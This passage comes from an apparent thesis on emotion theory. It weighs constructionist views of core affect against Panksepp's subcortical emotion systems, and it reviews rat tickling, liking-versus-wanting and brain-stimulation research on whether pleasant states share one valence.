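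The thesis then proposes four natural kinds, one for each quarter of the circumplex: pleasant and aroused, pleasant and calm, unpleasant and aroused, and unpleasant and calm. But the table listing their properties assigns nearly every property to valence alone or to arousal alone. People sweat more when they are aroused, for example, whether they feel good or bad. A researcher could predict what will happen in someone who is excited by adding the effects of pleasure to the effects of arousal, without needing a separate kind for excitement. The main exception is facial tension, where valence determines which muscle contracts and arousal determines how strongly. The proposed mechanisms do not separate the four groups either, since the left hemisphere is supposed to produce both excited and calm pleasure.

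The results for sweating suggest that arousal is a magnitude. Martinez Bedard cites a finding that skin conductance, which depends on sweat gland activity, rises steadily as people look at more arousing pictures. We would expect this if arousal came in amounts, and it gives no reason to divide arousal into a high kind and a low one.

Restricting the claim to positive affect also leaves Scarantino's question about heterogeneity unanswered. Positive affect includes both the thrill of a race and the calm of an evening by the fire. The nuns' diaries are slight evidence that positive affect in general leads to a longer life. But the researchers counted words, and a nun's choice of words might reflect her health, temperament or writing habits as well as how often she felt good. If most discoveries about excitement do not apply to contentment, positive affect would fail the same test as core affect.

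### Giving up natural kinds

Constructionists may not need natural kinds. Zachar (2021), in *The Psychological Construction of Emotion*, compares Russell and Barrett with the early empiricists, who doubted that things have essences that determine how people must classify them. He also argues that Russell's and Barrett's views have become different and possibly competing research programmes, Imre Lakatos's term for a series of theories that develop from shared central commitments. A defence of core affect that suits Russell may therefore not suit Barrett.

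In *Constituting Emotional Phenomena*, Zachar (2025) connects psychological construction with resemblance nominalism, a view he attributes to John Locke. On this view, things resemble one another in many ways, and people decide which resemblances to name. Scientists do the same when they emphasize some features of emotional episodes over others. Their choice is not inevitable, and they may revise it later. Zachar's example is how definitions have changed on whether animals experience emotion.

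On this view, dinner and play can really resemble each other in being pleasant. Whether valence is a natural kind then depends partly on which resemblances scientists have reason to name. A constructionist could therefore keep using "core affect" without finding a mechanism that all its instances share. But this view also weakens the contrast Barrett began with. She could say that core affect is a more useful category than fear for some purposes, but not that core affect is a natural category and fear is one that people invented.

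In later work, Barrett compares emotion categories to biological species. Before Darwin, many naturalists thought of a species as a type with a fixed essence and regarded variation as error, whereas Darwin thought of it as a population of unique individuals, whose differences matter because some suit a particular environment better than others. Barrett calls this population thinking and applies it to anger. When angry, you might shout at a driver who cuts in front of you, calmly take a sharp knife from your child, or smile at a colleague who has criticised you in front of others. No bodily response has to occur in all three cases, and their average might describe none of them.

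This comparison may support the natural kinds that Barrett meant to reject. Species are the standard examples of Boyd's property clusters. In 2006, Barrett said that a property cluster must be reliably present in every instance of a kind, which is partly why her evidence of variability counted against emotions as natural kinds. Boyd doesn't require this. If variation is normal within a species, variation in anger doesn't prove that anger isn't a kind. Barrett can still argue that anger lacks anything comparable to common descent and interbreeding, which keep the members of a species alike. She thinks that much of what unites instances of an emotion is the word for it, because children learn to group very different events under the word "angry".

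Population thinking has different consequences for valence, which Barrett treats as a feature of feelings and not as a system in the brain. Valence in this sense fits the description of a magnitude better than that of a kind. Weight, for example, is a magnitude that every animal in a population has. It is not a species, but it may still help to explain which animals survive the winter.

### Kurth's defence of biological mechanisms

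Constructionists could also be wrong about emotions, whatever they say about core affect. Kurth (2018) argues in *Are Emotions Psychological Constructions?* that they dismiss biological mechanisms too early. On his reading, they hold that a person has an emotion by applying a concept such as fear to a felt change in valence and arousal, and that the concept then affects what the person thinks and does.

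In one of Kurth's examples, a customer orders decaffeinated coffee and sits down to read about an alarming turn in foreign policy. The barista has served regular coffee by mistake, and the customer becomes jittery. If the barista remarks that the article seems upsetting, the customer may agree and, on the constructionist view, would therefore be afraid. If the barista instead admits the mistake, the customer will blame the caffeine and not be afraid. Kurth accepts that emotions depend on context, but finds it implausible that they depend on a chance remark in this way. On a theory of affect programmes, the customer is afraid only if the relevant mechanism is active.

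Experiments on attribution give constructionists mixed support. In some studies, people who were nervous about giving a speech stuttered less if they believed a pill had caused their unease, but other studies found no such effect. Kurth adds that thinking about the pill may have distracted people from the speech.

Kurth also discusses experiments in which political scientists showed people invented news stories that challenged their opinions and recorded what information they looked for next. Angry people should look for material that supports their side, while anxious people should search more openly. They did so when the stories concerned affirmative action or economic policy. When the stories concerned immigration, people behaved as if angry whether they reported anger or anxiety. Kurth suggests, as one possibility, that the immigration stories activated both emotions, that anger had more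 influence on behaviour, and that people differed only in which emotion they reported. But this explanation is as post hoc as the constructionist appeal to context that he criticises.

The results are also a problem mainly for Barrett. Kurth attributes the same theory to Russell, but Russell denies that Alice has to classify herself as afraid before she runs. He could accept that people who report different emotions sometimes behave alike.

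Kurth concludes that it is premature to deny that emotions are natural kinds, because at least some of them may depend on affect programmes. This modest conclusion is compatible with valence being a single property. In explaining the immigration results, he assumes that the anger and anxiety programmes both produce unpleasant arousal, and that the two feelings are similar enough for people to mistake one for the other. Separate emotion mechanisms could therefore all contribute to one quantity of displeasure, or each could produce its own kind of displeasure, which people have learned to call by the same name.

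## Panksepp's subcortical emotion systems

If anger and anxiety have separate mechanisms, Panksepp would expect each to produce its own kind of displeasure. He held that mammals inherit several distinct feelings, which arise in regions beneath the cerebral cortex and do not depend on thought. *Affect before diagnosis*, which applies his framework to psychiatry, describes how he spent nearly five decades mapping the systems behind these feelings. He stimulated animals' brains, damaged small parts of them, gave the animals drugs and measured their brain chemistry.

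On Panksepp's view, the SEEKING system makes the parent's wait for good news exciting, and the PLAY system makes the game with the child fun. The feeling involved in the dinner falls outside his seven systems, which cover only emotional affects, such as fear. He distinguished these from sensory affects, such as the pleasure of a taste, and from homeostatic affects, such as hunger, which concern the body's needs.

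### The seven systems

Panksepp listed four systems in 1982 and seven by 1998. *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects* (2007) explains that the capitals in the systems' names mark a claim about the brain. RAGE, for example, is a circuit that may be necessary for anger but is not sufficient for everything people call anger.

The regions and chemicals in the table come mainly from that paper; from *Of Mice and Men* (2007), a critical reply by Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues; and from *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions*. All seven systems include part of the periaqueductal grey (PAG), a midbrain region. Several also include the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), a small forebrain region.

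| System and feeling | Typical behaviour | Main regions | Main chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKING: eager interest | Sniffing, exploring, foraging | Ventral tegmental area, medial forebrain bundle, nucleus accumbens, lateral hypothalamus, PAG | Dopamine; also glutamate, opioids, orexin and neurotensin |
| RAGE: anger | Hissing, biting, attacking | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, PAG | Substance P |
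| FEAR: anxiety | Freezing, then fleeing | Amygdala, BNST, anterior and medial hypothalamus, dorsal PAG | Benzodiazepine drugs reduce it |
| LUST: sexual arousal | Copulation and mating postures | Medial amygdala, medial preoptic area (males), ventromedial hypothalamus (females), PAG | Sex hormones; possibly vasopressin in males |
| CARE: nurturance | Building nests, retrieving and nursing young | Medial preoptic area, BNST, ventral tegmental area, PAG | Oxytocin |
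| PANIC/GRIEF: separation distress | Crying out when alone | Anterior cingulate, BNST, preoptic area, dorsomedial thalamus, dorsal PAG | Opioids, oxytocin and prolactin reduce it |
| PLAY: social joy | Chasing, pouncing, pinning | Dorsomedial and parafascicular thalamus, ventral PAG (proposed) | Opioids, dopamine and norepinephrine (proposed) |

*Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) describes a two-part test for a basic emotion system. Passing a crude electric current through a small region of the brain must reliably evoke coherent emotional behaviour, and the animal must show that it finds the resulting state pleasant or aversive by seeking or avoiding the stimulation. Because the current doesn't specify how the animal should behave, Panksepp infers that an inherited circuit organises the behaviour.

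Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, adds several criteria. The circuit should produce changes in the heart and other organs, and at first respond to only a few unlearned triggers. It should influence what the animal perceives and learns, and come under the control of higher brain regions as the animal matures. Its activity should also outlast whatever set it off, though Panksepp admits that researchers have not studied this well with artificial stimulation. When surgeons stimulate the PAG in people, the intense feelings subside soon after the current stops. He suggests this is because the patients have no thoughts to sustain the feelings.

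The number of systems depends partly on how one defines a basic system. Panksepp left out social dominance, which he thought animals acquire, and treated disgust as a sensory affect. *Affective Neuronal Selection* includes both as basic systems and divides SEEKING into separate components for liking and wanting.

Panksepp also distinguished three levels of emotional processing. Primary processes are unlearned, such as a young rat's fear of the smell of a cat. Secondary processes add learning to these, as when a rat that has been threatened by a cat comes to fear the sight of one too. Tertiary processes are thoughts about feelings, as when someone lies awake wondering why they are so anxious. Panksepp thought most everyday human emotions mix all three levels, so he could accept a good deal of what constructionists say about adult life. But he insisted that primary feelings are conscious, even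 in an animal that cannot reflect on them.

### From behaviour to reward

One of Panksepp's earliest experiments shows why he needed the second part of the test. In his doctoral research, he produced two kinds of attack by stimulating rats' brains. Stimulating some sites made a rat attack another rat in an apparent rage, while stimulating others made it quietly bite a mouse, as a predator would. The rats would work to turn the first kind of stimulation off and the second kind on, so one state was aversive and the other rewarding. Panksepp's school now attributes the quiet biting to SEEKING.

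Researchers can also test for reward after the current has stopped. In a typical place preference test, a rat receives stimulation in one of two compartments that it can tell apart. Later, with the current off, it can move freely between them. If it spends more time where it received the stimulation, the state was probably rewarding, and if it keeps away, the state was probably aversive.

Rats' calls are another measure of how they feel. Rats make short chirps at about 50 kHz, too high for people to hear, when they play or someone tickles them. Panksepp reports that rats will stimulate themselves at every brain site where electrical current evokes these chirps. Rats also make long calls at about 22 kHz in threatening situations, which he regards as complaints. But Barrett and colleagues point out that adult rats also make 22-kHz calls during copulation, so these calls are a less reliable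 sign of how a rat feels.

All these measures distinguish states an animal wants from states it does not. They can show that PLAY and SEEKING are both rewarding, but not that the two rewards feel different. Panksepp knew this and wanted more experiments on whether animals can tell the states apart. He cites a 1974 study in which rats learned to distinguish rewarding stimulation of the septal area from rewarding stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle. This result does not settle whether the pleasure itself differed, because the rats could have used some other difference between the two states, just as people can tell strawberry from vanilla without feeling two kinds of pleasure.

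Experiments on cats suggest how the RAGE system is organised. Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger evoked rage by stimulating the amygdala, the hypothalamus or the PAG, and then damaged one of the other regions. Damage to the hypothalamus or the PAG abolished rage evoked from the amygdala. Rage evoked from the hypothalamus needed the PAG but not the amygdala, and rage evoked from the PAG needed neither of the other regions. Davis and Montag conclude that the lowest level, the PAG, matters most. The same may not be true of rats, in which damage to the PAG reduces attacks only mildly and temporarily, according to Barrett and colleagues. This finding makes it harder to claim that all mammals share one RAGE circuit.

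### Animals without a cortex

If primary emotions arise beneath the cortex, they should survive its removal. Davis and Montag describe a review by Ian Whishaw of rats that had lost their cortex soon after birth. These rats played as much as other juveniles and showed most of the normal components of attack and defence. Six of eight females raised their litters successfully.

Panksepp's group found that rats that had lost their cortex were as keen to play as others, although they pinned their partners less often and for less time. Control experiments suggested that poorer movement and sensation explained the difference. In an informal test, 16 graduate students watched two young rats for 30 minutes, one without a cortex and one whose cortex had been left intact in sham surgery. When the students had to say which was which, most chose incorrectly.

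Much smaller injuries lower in the brain had a larger effect. Damage to the parafascicular region of the thalamus reduced pinning by 73%, and the rats also made fewer attempts to start play. Panksepp took this as evidence that the region contributes to the motivation to play. Barrett and colleagues object that the damage also cut nerve fibres passing through the region. They also cite a 2002 study, co-authored by Panksepp, of rats that had just played. It found no increase in a chemical marker of recent neural activity in the dorsomedial thalamus or the ventral PAG, two of the regions he had proposed for PLAY. The evidence that rats can play without a cortex is therefore better than the evidence for any particular PLAY circuit.

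Some children are born with almost no cortex. Davis and Montag cite the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's observations that these children smile and laugh, and that they fuss, cry and arch their backs when something displeases them. Because they do so in appropriate circumstances, it is natural to think that they feel something, but like the rats, they cannot tell anyone whether they do.

### What stimulated people report

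Panksepp cites cases in which stimulating patients' brains beneath the cortex during surgery produced sudden sadness, panic, or laughter with a feeling of mirth. He regards the match between what these patients reported feeling and how stimulated animals behave as strong evidence that the animals have similar feelings.

Barrett and colleagues reply with a study by Eric Halgren and others, who stimulated the temporal lobes, including the amygdala, of 36 patients a total of 3,495 times. Only 267 stimulations, or about 8%, produced any mental response. Eight patients reported emotions such as fear, anger or tension, 35 times in all. Stimulating the same place produced different experiences in different people, and the type of experience depended more on the patient's personality than on the electrode's exact position.

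These numbers are a serious problem for the view that stimulating the amygdala reliably produces fear. They are less of a problem for Panksepp, who said that the amygdala was not a prime site for evoking feelings and that the best sites were lower in the brain, especially in the PAG. To test his theory properly, researchers would need to stimulate those sites just as systematically, and report the failures as well as the striking cases.

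Elliot Valenstein and colleagues also found that electrodes in what seems to be the same place often evoke different behaviour in different animals. In their experiments, stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat food pellets, but not the same pellets ground into a mash, which a hungry rat would eat. If there were no pellets, some rats drank or gnawed wood instead, and continued to do so after the pellets came back. The stimulation had evidently not made them hungry. Panksepp's theory can explain this result fairly easily, because he describes SEEKING as a general urge to pursue whatever is available. The differences between animals are harder for the theory to explain.

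### More than one good and one bad feeling

In 2007, Panksepp used this research to argue against Barrett's theory that people construct emotions from core affect. He took the theory to imply that people inherit only one positive and one negative feeling, and argued that mammals inherit more. He also argued that Barrett had overlooked the evidence for this because she relied on brain imaging and bodily measurements in humans, which he thought were poorly suited to detecting the relevant circuits.

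Panksepp's best evidence comes from the effects of drugs. Benzodiazepines reduce fear in animals but have little effect on their distress when separated from companions. Very low doses of opioids do roughly the reverse. Similarly, in people, the early drugs that relieved general anxiety were not the ones that prevented panic attacks. If all displeasure came from a single mechanism, a drug that acted on it should relieve every kind.

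The drugs might instead act on the causes of displeasure. Fear and separation distress could depend on different chemicals, and so respond to different drugs, but still contribute to one quantity of displeasure. Panksepp's results make it unlikely that one mechanism produces negative states from start to finish, but they do not exclude a shared final stage.

He also points out that people and animals can easily distinguish the effects of opioids from those of cocaine, although both are rewarding. This shows that the two states differ, but not that they differ in valence, since cocaine also makes people much more alert and Barrett's theory allows pleasant states to differ in arousal.

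In Panksepp's evolutionary argument, feelings help animals anticipate their needs. Hunger prompts an animal to eat before its reserves run dangerously low, and thirst does the same for water. Panksepp asks how feelings could anticipate such different needs if they were only good or bad. An animal that merely felt bad would not know whether to look for food or water. But hunger and thirst could be different sensations that are unpleasant in the same way, so the argument doesn't show that there are different kinds of displeasure.

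Panksepp was less certain about valence than about his seven systems. He suggested that "positive" and "negative" might be umbrella concepts that people use to simplify how they think or talk about their feelings. He also said that the brain might contain both specific emotions and a more general positive and negative affect, and that neuroscientists did not yet have enough evidence to decide.

### Circuits for behaviour and circuits for feeling

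Barrett and colleagues accept that neural circuits produce many or all of the behaviours Panksepp studied. Their main objection is that a circuit for a behaviour need not be a circuit for a feeling. Some patients in early stimulation studies laughed without feeling pleasure.

They make different objections to different systems. They argue that RAGE groups together defensive and offensive attacks, which have partly separate circuits. For FEAR, freezing may be a way for an animal to stay alert while it finds out whether something is dangerous. Infant rats' distress calls may be a by-product of how they regulate their temperature, because a pup that loses its mother also gets cold. For SEEKING, neurons in the nucleus accumbens respond to bitter quinine as well as to sugar, so their activity cannot simply mean that something good is coming.

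Barrett and colleagues regard the circuits for LUST and CARE as well mapped but doubt that rats feel anything as specific as lust or love. Mother rats will work to get their pups back, which shows that they want the pups. Female rats sometimes prefer a place where they have mated, but only if they could control the pace. The same sexual behaviour can therefore be rewarding or not, depending on the circumstances. This is a reason not to infer an animal's feelings from its behaviour alone, although a behavioural test, place preference, did reveal the difference.

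Panksepp can say that he never relied on behaviour alone. His rats worked to turn stimulation on or off, which they would have no reason to do if the circuits only moved muscles. This is a good answer to the charge that he studied only movement. It is weaker evidence for seven feelings, because Barrett and colleagues can explain the same choices by saying that the rats felt good or bad. They agree that stimulation can produce pleasant or unpleasant affect, but hold that anything more specific is an inference.

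### The 2017 exchange

Neither side had shown that the rats consciously felt anything. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux calls the inherited circuits that deal with problems such as predators "survival circuits", and does not assume that they generate feelings. He is more willing than Barrett to accept that these circuits exist, but disagrees with Panksepp about what they do.

Panksepp, Lane and colleagues (2017) tried to narrow the dispute in *Reconciling cognitive and affective neuroscience perspectives on the brain basis*. Panksepp and Mark Solms defended the theory that feelings arise beneath the cortex, while Ryan Smith and Richard Lane argued that feelings also require the cortex. Both pairs agreed that healthy humans and other animals often have conscious feelings, that emotional experience requires subcortical activity, and that subcortical circuits are broadly similar across mammals.

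Panksepp and Solms think that subcortical activity is enough to produce emotional feelings. Smith and Lane think that the cortex must also represent the emotional reaction, and that this representation must become available to memory, thought and deliberate action. They cite a study in which stimulation beneath the cortex changed patients' moods only if activity spread to cortical and neighbouring regions. In their view, rats and children without a cortex may react emotionally and learn from rewards without feeling anything.

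To support this, Smith and Lane point out that some learning is unconscious, and that animals can learn even under general anaesthesia. Panksepp and Solms find it more plausible that rewards work because they feel good. Learning under anaesthesia shows that learning alone does not prove feeling. But an awake rat that repeatedly works for stimulation behaves much more like people do when they enjoy a reward, so the comparison with an unconscious animal is limited.

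The two pairs also disagree about how circuits correspond to emotions. Panksepp and Solms match each system to one basic feeling, so that RAGE produces anger and SEEKING produces enthusiasm. Smith and Lane think one circuit may contribute to different feelings in different situations, and several circuits may lead to the same feeling. They want researchers to test the seven-system model against its rivals with newer techniques. Panksepp and Solms also see promise in using light or specially designed drugs to control selected neurons more precisely than an electric current can.

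van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, propose a different settlement. They suggest that theories of basic emotions explain emotion, whereas Barrett's theory explains feeling, so the two may supplement each other. This might suit a theorist who studies facial expressions. It would not have suited Panksepp, whose main claim was that the inherited systems generate feelings.

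Smith and Lane's view of valence is closer to Panksepp's. They find it plausible that valence is innate, because a brain has to value some responses above others to choose between them. They suggest that freezing and fleeing could be two separate inherited patterns, each with negative valence when an animal experiences it, and that people learn to call both of them fear. If so, the unpleasantness would be older than the category of fear, and several circuits could share it.

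## Whether different positive affects share one valence

If several circuits can produce the same unpleasantness, as Smith and Lane suggest, several might also produce the same pleasantness. Four of Panksepp's systems are positive: SEEKING, PLAY, CARE and LUST. Panksepp (2011) reports in *The basic emotional circuits of mammalian brains* that animals will switch on electrical stimulation that makes them explore, make playful sounds, become sexually eager or act maternally. He concludes that all four states feel good. They might share one kind of pleasantness, or each might have its own.

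### What the four systems have in common

The table combines Panksepp's descriptions, findings on tickling, and the results on mating and mothering that Barrett and colleagues discussed in their reply to him.

| System | Main triggers | What the animal does | Signs of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Cues that predict something useful, but also ordinary surroundings | Explores and approaches, then eats, drinks or mates | Stimulates itself at sites from the midbrain to the frontal cortex |
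| PLAY | A playmate or a tickling hand, especially after a time without play | Pounces, chases, wrestles and chirps | Asks for tickling and returns to where it happened |
| CARE | Hormonal changes at the end of pregnancy | Builds a nest, then retrieves and nurses pups | Works to get its pups back |
| LUST | Sex hormones, from puberty onwards | Courts and mates | Females may return to where they mated, if they controlled the pace |

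The systems also differ in what interferes with them. Animals that lose dopamine stop pursuing rewards, and a playing rat stops chirping when something upsets it. For LUST and CARE, Panksepp lists the hormones that promote each system but no treatment that blocks it.

Panksepp's four positive emotion systems, SEEKING, LUST, CARE and PLAY, overlap more in their chemistry than in their triggers. Oxytocin makes females readier to mate and helps mothers bond with their young, and Panksepp thinks evolution reused a chemical of sex for mothering. He also suggests that SEEKING, which depends on dopamine, helps motivate play and contributes to some extent to every other system. SEEKING could therefore be active whenever any of the four is stimulated, which would explain why animals switch on all four kinds of stimulation. But then the four states might share eagerness rather than pleasure.

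### Tickling rats

Rats seem to need little experience of play to enjoy tickling. *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal* reports that rats raised with fewer opportunities to play responded to tickling as positively as other rats, although individuals varied a lot. This fits Panksepp's view that the PLAY system is inherited.

Hayashi, Tateishi and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats*, looked for a brain mechanism behind rats' response to tickling. They trained young male rats for ten minutes a day over ten days. When a rat stood up with its front paws against the cage wall, the experimenter rolled it onto its back and tickled its belly. On the first day, the rats avoided the hand and rarely chirped. By the tenth, they chirped far more and stood up more often.

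The researchers then put each rat in a box with two striped rooms. They tickled it in whichever room it had liked less, for five minutes a day over three days, and left it alone in the other room for the same amount of time. Later, when the rats could move freely and nobody tickled them, they spent more time in the tickling room than they had before.

Tickling increased activity in the nucleus accumbens and in one part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. After repeated tickling, both regions also had more receptors for oxytocin. The researchers used a virus to make the hypothalamic cells with these receptors sensitive to a drug that silences them. On the drug, the rats chirped less, touched the hand less and accepted less tickling. They also no longer showed a significant preference for the tickling room, whereas rats without the drug-sensitive cells did. Blocking the oxytocin receptors directly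 had much the same effects.

Hayashi and colleagues conclude that the rats found tickling less pleasant. This is plausible, especially given the drop in chirping, but the missing preference could have another explanation. The rats received the drug before the tickling sessions and accepted less tickling during them, so they had less reason to go back, however much they enjoyed each tickle.

Some of the drugged rats stood up as if asking for tickling, then resisted when the experimenter tried to roll them over. They may have wanted tickling without enjoying it, or stood up out of habit.

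The same part of the hypothalamus is involved in mating and maternal behaviour. If one group of oxytocin-sensitive cells made play, mating and mothering pleasant, three of the four positive states would have a common cause. But Hayashi and colleagues tested only tickling, and the earlier work they cite links the region to how animals behave when they mate or care for young, not to whether they enjoy it. The region is also involved in aggression, so its cells are unlikely to be specialised for pleasure.

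Even less is known about people. According to *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*, tickling and laughter activate regions including the hypothalamus, the nucleus accumbens and the PAG. But most of the researchers wanted to explain laughter, so their results reveal little about what makes some tickling pleasant.

### One core affect or several

Panksepp and Russell debated their theories in *Categorical versus Dimensional Models of Affect* (2012), a book edited by Peter Zachar and Ralph Ellis. Each answered the same eleven questions, then replied to the other and to a group of commentators. In his chapter, "In defense of multiple Core Affects", Panksepp applies Russell's term to the feelings produced by the emotion systems he describes, so he counts at least seven core affects. His main evidence is again brain stimulation. He had already suggested in 2007 that the brain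 may have as many affect systems as it has systems for emotional action.

Scarantino (2012) points out in his commentary, *Discrete emotions*, that seven affect systems could exist alongside Russell's single one. Which of them to call "core" is then mostly a matter of taste. If Scarantino is right, Panksepp could be correct about PLAY and LUST while Russell is correct about valence, and counting the systems does not tell us whether they share one kind of pleasantness.

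Scarantino thinks the real dispute is about causes. Russell replies to Panksepp that scientists "need no extra mechanism" to explain why the components of an emotion occur together. He offers three other explanations. Features of the environment may occur together, so their separate effects do too. One component may cause another, as when a facial expression changes a person's breathing and then their heart rate. Or something not specific to emotion, such as attention, may affect several components at once. Russell compares a textbook case of fear to a royal flush in poker, which players can explain by the rules and the laws of chance.

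Scarantino replies that chance is a poor explanation for reactions that keep occurring together. Animals that meet bears, for example, repeatedly show a similar set of reactions, all of which help them avoid danger. One could say the same about young rats, which pounce, wrestle and chirp whenever they get together. This is a good reason to believe in a mechanism for play, but not in a distinct pleasure of play. Scarantino also notes that Panksepp allows his systems to operate without producing a feeling. PLAY could therefore be a natural kind in Boyd's sense even if some instances of it involved no feeling.

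Russell also objects to the systems' names, because SEEKING is sometimes active when nobody would ordinarily say that an animal is seeking anything, and people sometimes seek things when it is inactive. Scarantino accepts a name if the ordinary word usually describes what is happening when the system is active, and would otherwise prefer an invented name. By the same standard, calling a system "positive" is justified only if its activity is usually pleasant.

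Ronald de Sousa, one of the few analytic philosophers to have written about why emotions are hard to put into words, contributed a commentary on the debate, *Valence, reductionism, and the ineffable* (2012). According to Silva's *The Ineffable as Radical*, de Sousa thinks that experience has non-conceptual content, and that some of that content is lost when we describe it because language consists of concepts. De Sousa admits that this applies to all perception, including the taste of a pear. Silva adds that in emotion, the content that is hard to put into words is evaluative.

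Pleasant feelings are hard to describe, which makes it hard to settle whether they share one valence by asking people. Someone who calls both sex and a game of tag pleasant may be leaving out a difference in the degree or kind of pleasure. But a single shared quality could also be hard to describe, so the difficulty favors neither Panksepp nor Russell.

### Liking and wanting

Even one reward can be positive in more than one sense. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the hedonic reaction to a reward, from wanting, the motivation to get it. He and other researchers measure liking by watching how rats react to tastes. Rats lick their lips after sugar and gape after something bitter, much as human babies do. If an experimenter puts the sugar directly into a rat's mouth, the rat can show whether it likes the taste without doing anything to get it.

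*The role of hedonics in the Human Affectome*, by Becker, Bräscher and colleagues, reviews what followed from this distinction. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to stimulate their own brains. Rats in such experiments kept pressing for hours, until they were exhausted. Dopamine later became popularly known as the "happy hormone", but the rats' persistence shows only that they wanted the stimulation, not that they liked it.

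When researchers block dopamine or destroy the neurons that release it, animals largely stop working for rewards and ignore things they used to pursue. Yet rats without dopamine still lick their lips when they taste sugar. Mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine in the brain learn faster and work harder for rewards. Stimulating the dopamine system in parts of the nucleus accumbens increases wanting without affecting liking.

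Opioids, the morphine-like chemicals the brain makes, do affect liking. Stimulating opioid receptors at certain sites, which Berridge calls hedonic hot spots, greatly increases a rat's liking for sugar. Researchers have confirmed hot spots in the nucleus accumbens, the nearby ventral pallidum, and the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem. There is some evidence for two more, in the insula and the orbitofrontal cortex. All of these regions except the parabrachial nucleus also contain cold spots, where the same stimulation reduces liking. Damage to the hot spot in the ventral pallidum can make a rat react to sugar with disgust.

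Dopamine can change wanting without changing liking, but opioids in the nucleus accumbens increase both. Becker and colleagues think this is probably because opioids cause dopamine release. They also cite recordings from the ventral pallidum in which different groups of neurons tracked liking and wanting, which supports the view that the two are separate processes even when they rise together.

Someone who keeps eating crisps that no longer taste good wants them more than they like them. A researcher who measured only how many crisps the person ate would record a strong positive response, while one who watched their face might not. "Positive" can therefore refer to wanting or to liking, but this does not mean there are two kinds of pleasure. If only liking is pleasant, wanting is a motive that usually accompanies pleasure, and the case for a single positive valence is easier to state because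 it doesn't have to cover both.

Applying these results to Panksepp's systems requires caution for two reasons. First, licking the lips is a behaviour, so Barrett and colleagues' objection to inferring feelings from behaviour applies to it too. Second, the pleasure of sweetness is a sensory affect, while the joy of play is an emotional one, so a hot spot for the pleasure of sweetness might have no role in the joy of play.

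### Whether SEEKING feels good

Panksepp agreed that SEEKING is more than a pleasure system and complained that researchers had long "misconceptualized" it as one. Before an animal has learned anything, he said, SEEKING leads it to look only for opportunities to explore. This is close to Berridge's "wanting", although Panksepp thought that animals learn to be attracted to specific rewards and that SEEKING was more basic.

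Panksepp insisted that SEEKING feels good, and associated it with enthusiasm and with the euphoria of drug users. Under his "Law of Affect", rewards work only by changing how an animal feels. If this is true, a rat that works to stimulate its SEEKING system must be enjoying itself.

The dopamine experiments are evidence against this inference. If dopamine makes a rat work harder for sugar that it likes no better, the extra effort does not measure extra pleasure in the sugar. Panksepp could reply that the rat enjoys the pursuit, which taste reactions would not reveal. That may well be true, since people enjoy looking forward to a holiday. But he would need evidence other than the effort itself. His best evidence is that rats chirp when they inject themselves with addictive drugs. Because he also treats these chirps as a sign of SEEKING, they could indicate eagerness rather than pleasure.

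SEEKING is also active when things are going badly. Panksepp thought that FEAR and RAGE both stimulate it, and used its role in other emotions to explain why stress releases dopamine. Someone searching the house for a passport an hour before leaving for the airport is strongly motivated and probably miserable. The parent waiting for news is similarly eager, but enjoys the wait because the news will almost certainly be good. If SEEKING is active in both cases, its activity alone cannot make anticipation pleasant.

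### Shared effects and shared causes

If rats prefer places where they explored, played, mated or looked after pups, the four states have a shared effect on learning. This would not establish mechanistic unity, because four separate causes could produce the same effect, just as coffee, an alarm clock and a crying baby can all wake a person up without having an ingredient in common. The shared effect may be enough for functional unity, and for Carruthers, who is interested in the part that valence plays in intuitive decisions.

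The causes must come together somewhere, because a rat shows all four preferences in the same way, by walking back to a place. Finding a brain region that matters for all four would therefore prove little about whether they share one valence. A drug that impaired memory for places would abolish all four preferences, and so would a drug that made rats too listless to move.

A manipulation that removed the pleasantness of all four states but left the behaviours intact would be much better evidence of a shared cause. The rats would explore, wrestle, mate and nurse as much as before, but would no longer prefer the places where they had done so. They would also need to learn to avoid a place where they had received a shock, to show that their memory for places still worked. If they stopped going back but still chirped during play, the manipulation might have removed wanting but not pleasure. If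 it made play unrewarding but left mating rewarding, the two would have different causes at that point in the brain, though these might still converge later.

A behaviour can occur without being rewarding, as when a female rat mates without controlling the pace. But rewarding and unrewarding mating happen in different circumstances, and researchers would need to produce the same result for all four states by changing one thing in the brain.

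Removing dopamine does not pass the test, because it stops animals from pursuing rewards but leaves their liking for sugar intact. Silencing oxytocin-sensitive cells in the hypothalamus may have made tickling less pleasant, but it also made rats resist being tickled. Damaging the hot spot in the ventral pallidum comes closer, because the rats can still taste sugar and react to it but no longer like it. However, liking sugar is a single sensory pleasure outside the four systems, and the damage makes sugar disgusting instead of neutral.

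Opioids may be the best candidates for a shared cause. They increase the liking for sweetness and help infants bond with their mothers, and Panksepp included them in the proposed chemistry of both PLAY and SEEKING. Researchers could test this by silencing the opioid hot spots one at a time and checking whether rats still enjoy being tickled, mating and being with their pups. Neither Panksepp nor Becker and colleagues describe a manipulation that removes the pleasantness of all four states. Becker and colleagues observe that researchers usually study pleasure as an accompaniment to other processes, and that its own mechanisms remain partly unknown.

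## Brain-imaging meta-analyses and the affective workspace hypothesis

Researchers can compare scans of healthy people's brains during pleasant, neutral and unpleasant experiences, though they cannot silence the hot spots one at a time to see which pleasures disappear. Many scanning studies are small, so Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect*, pooled 397 of them, published between 1993 and 2011. The studies had 6,827 participants and reported 914 contrasts, which are comparisons of brain activity in two conditions, such as looking at pleasant photographs and looking at neutral ones. Lindquist and colleagues wanted to know whether pleasure and displeasure depend on one brain system, on two, or on a set of regions that contribute to both.

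### How to pool brain scans

Some of the studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in neural activity. Others used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive tracer. For both, software divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and compares the two conditions in each one. Published papers usually list only the peaks, the coordinates where the difference was greatest.

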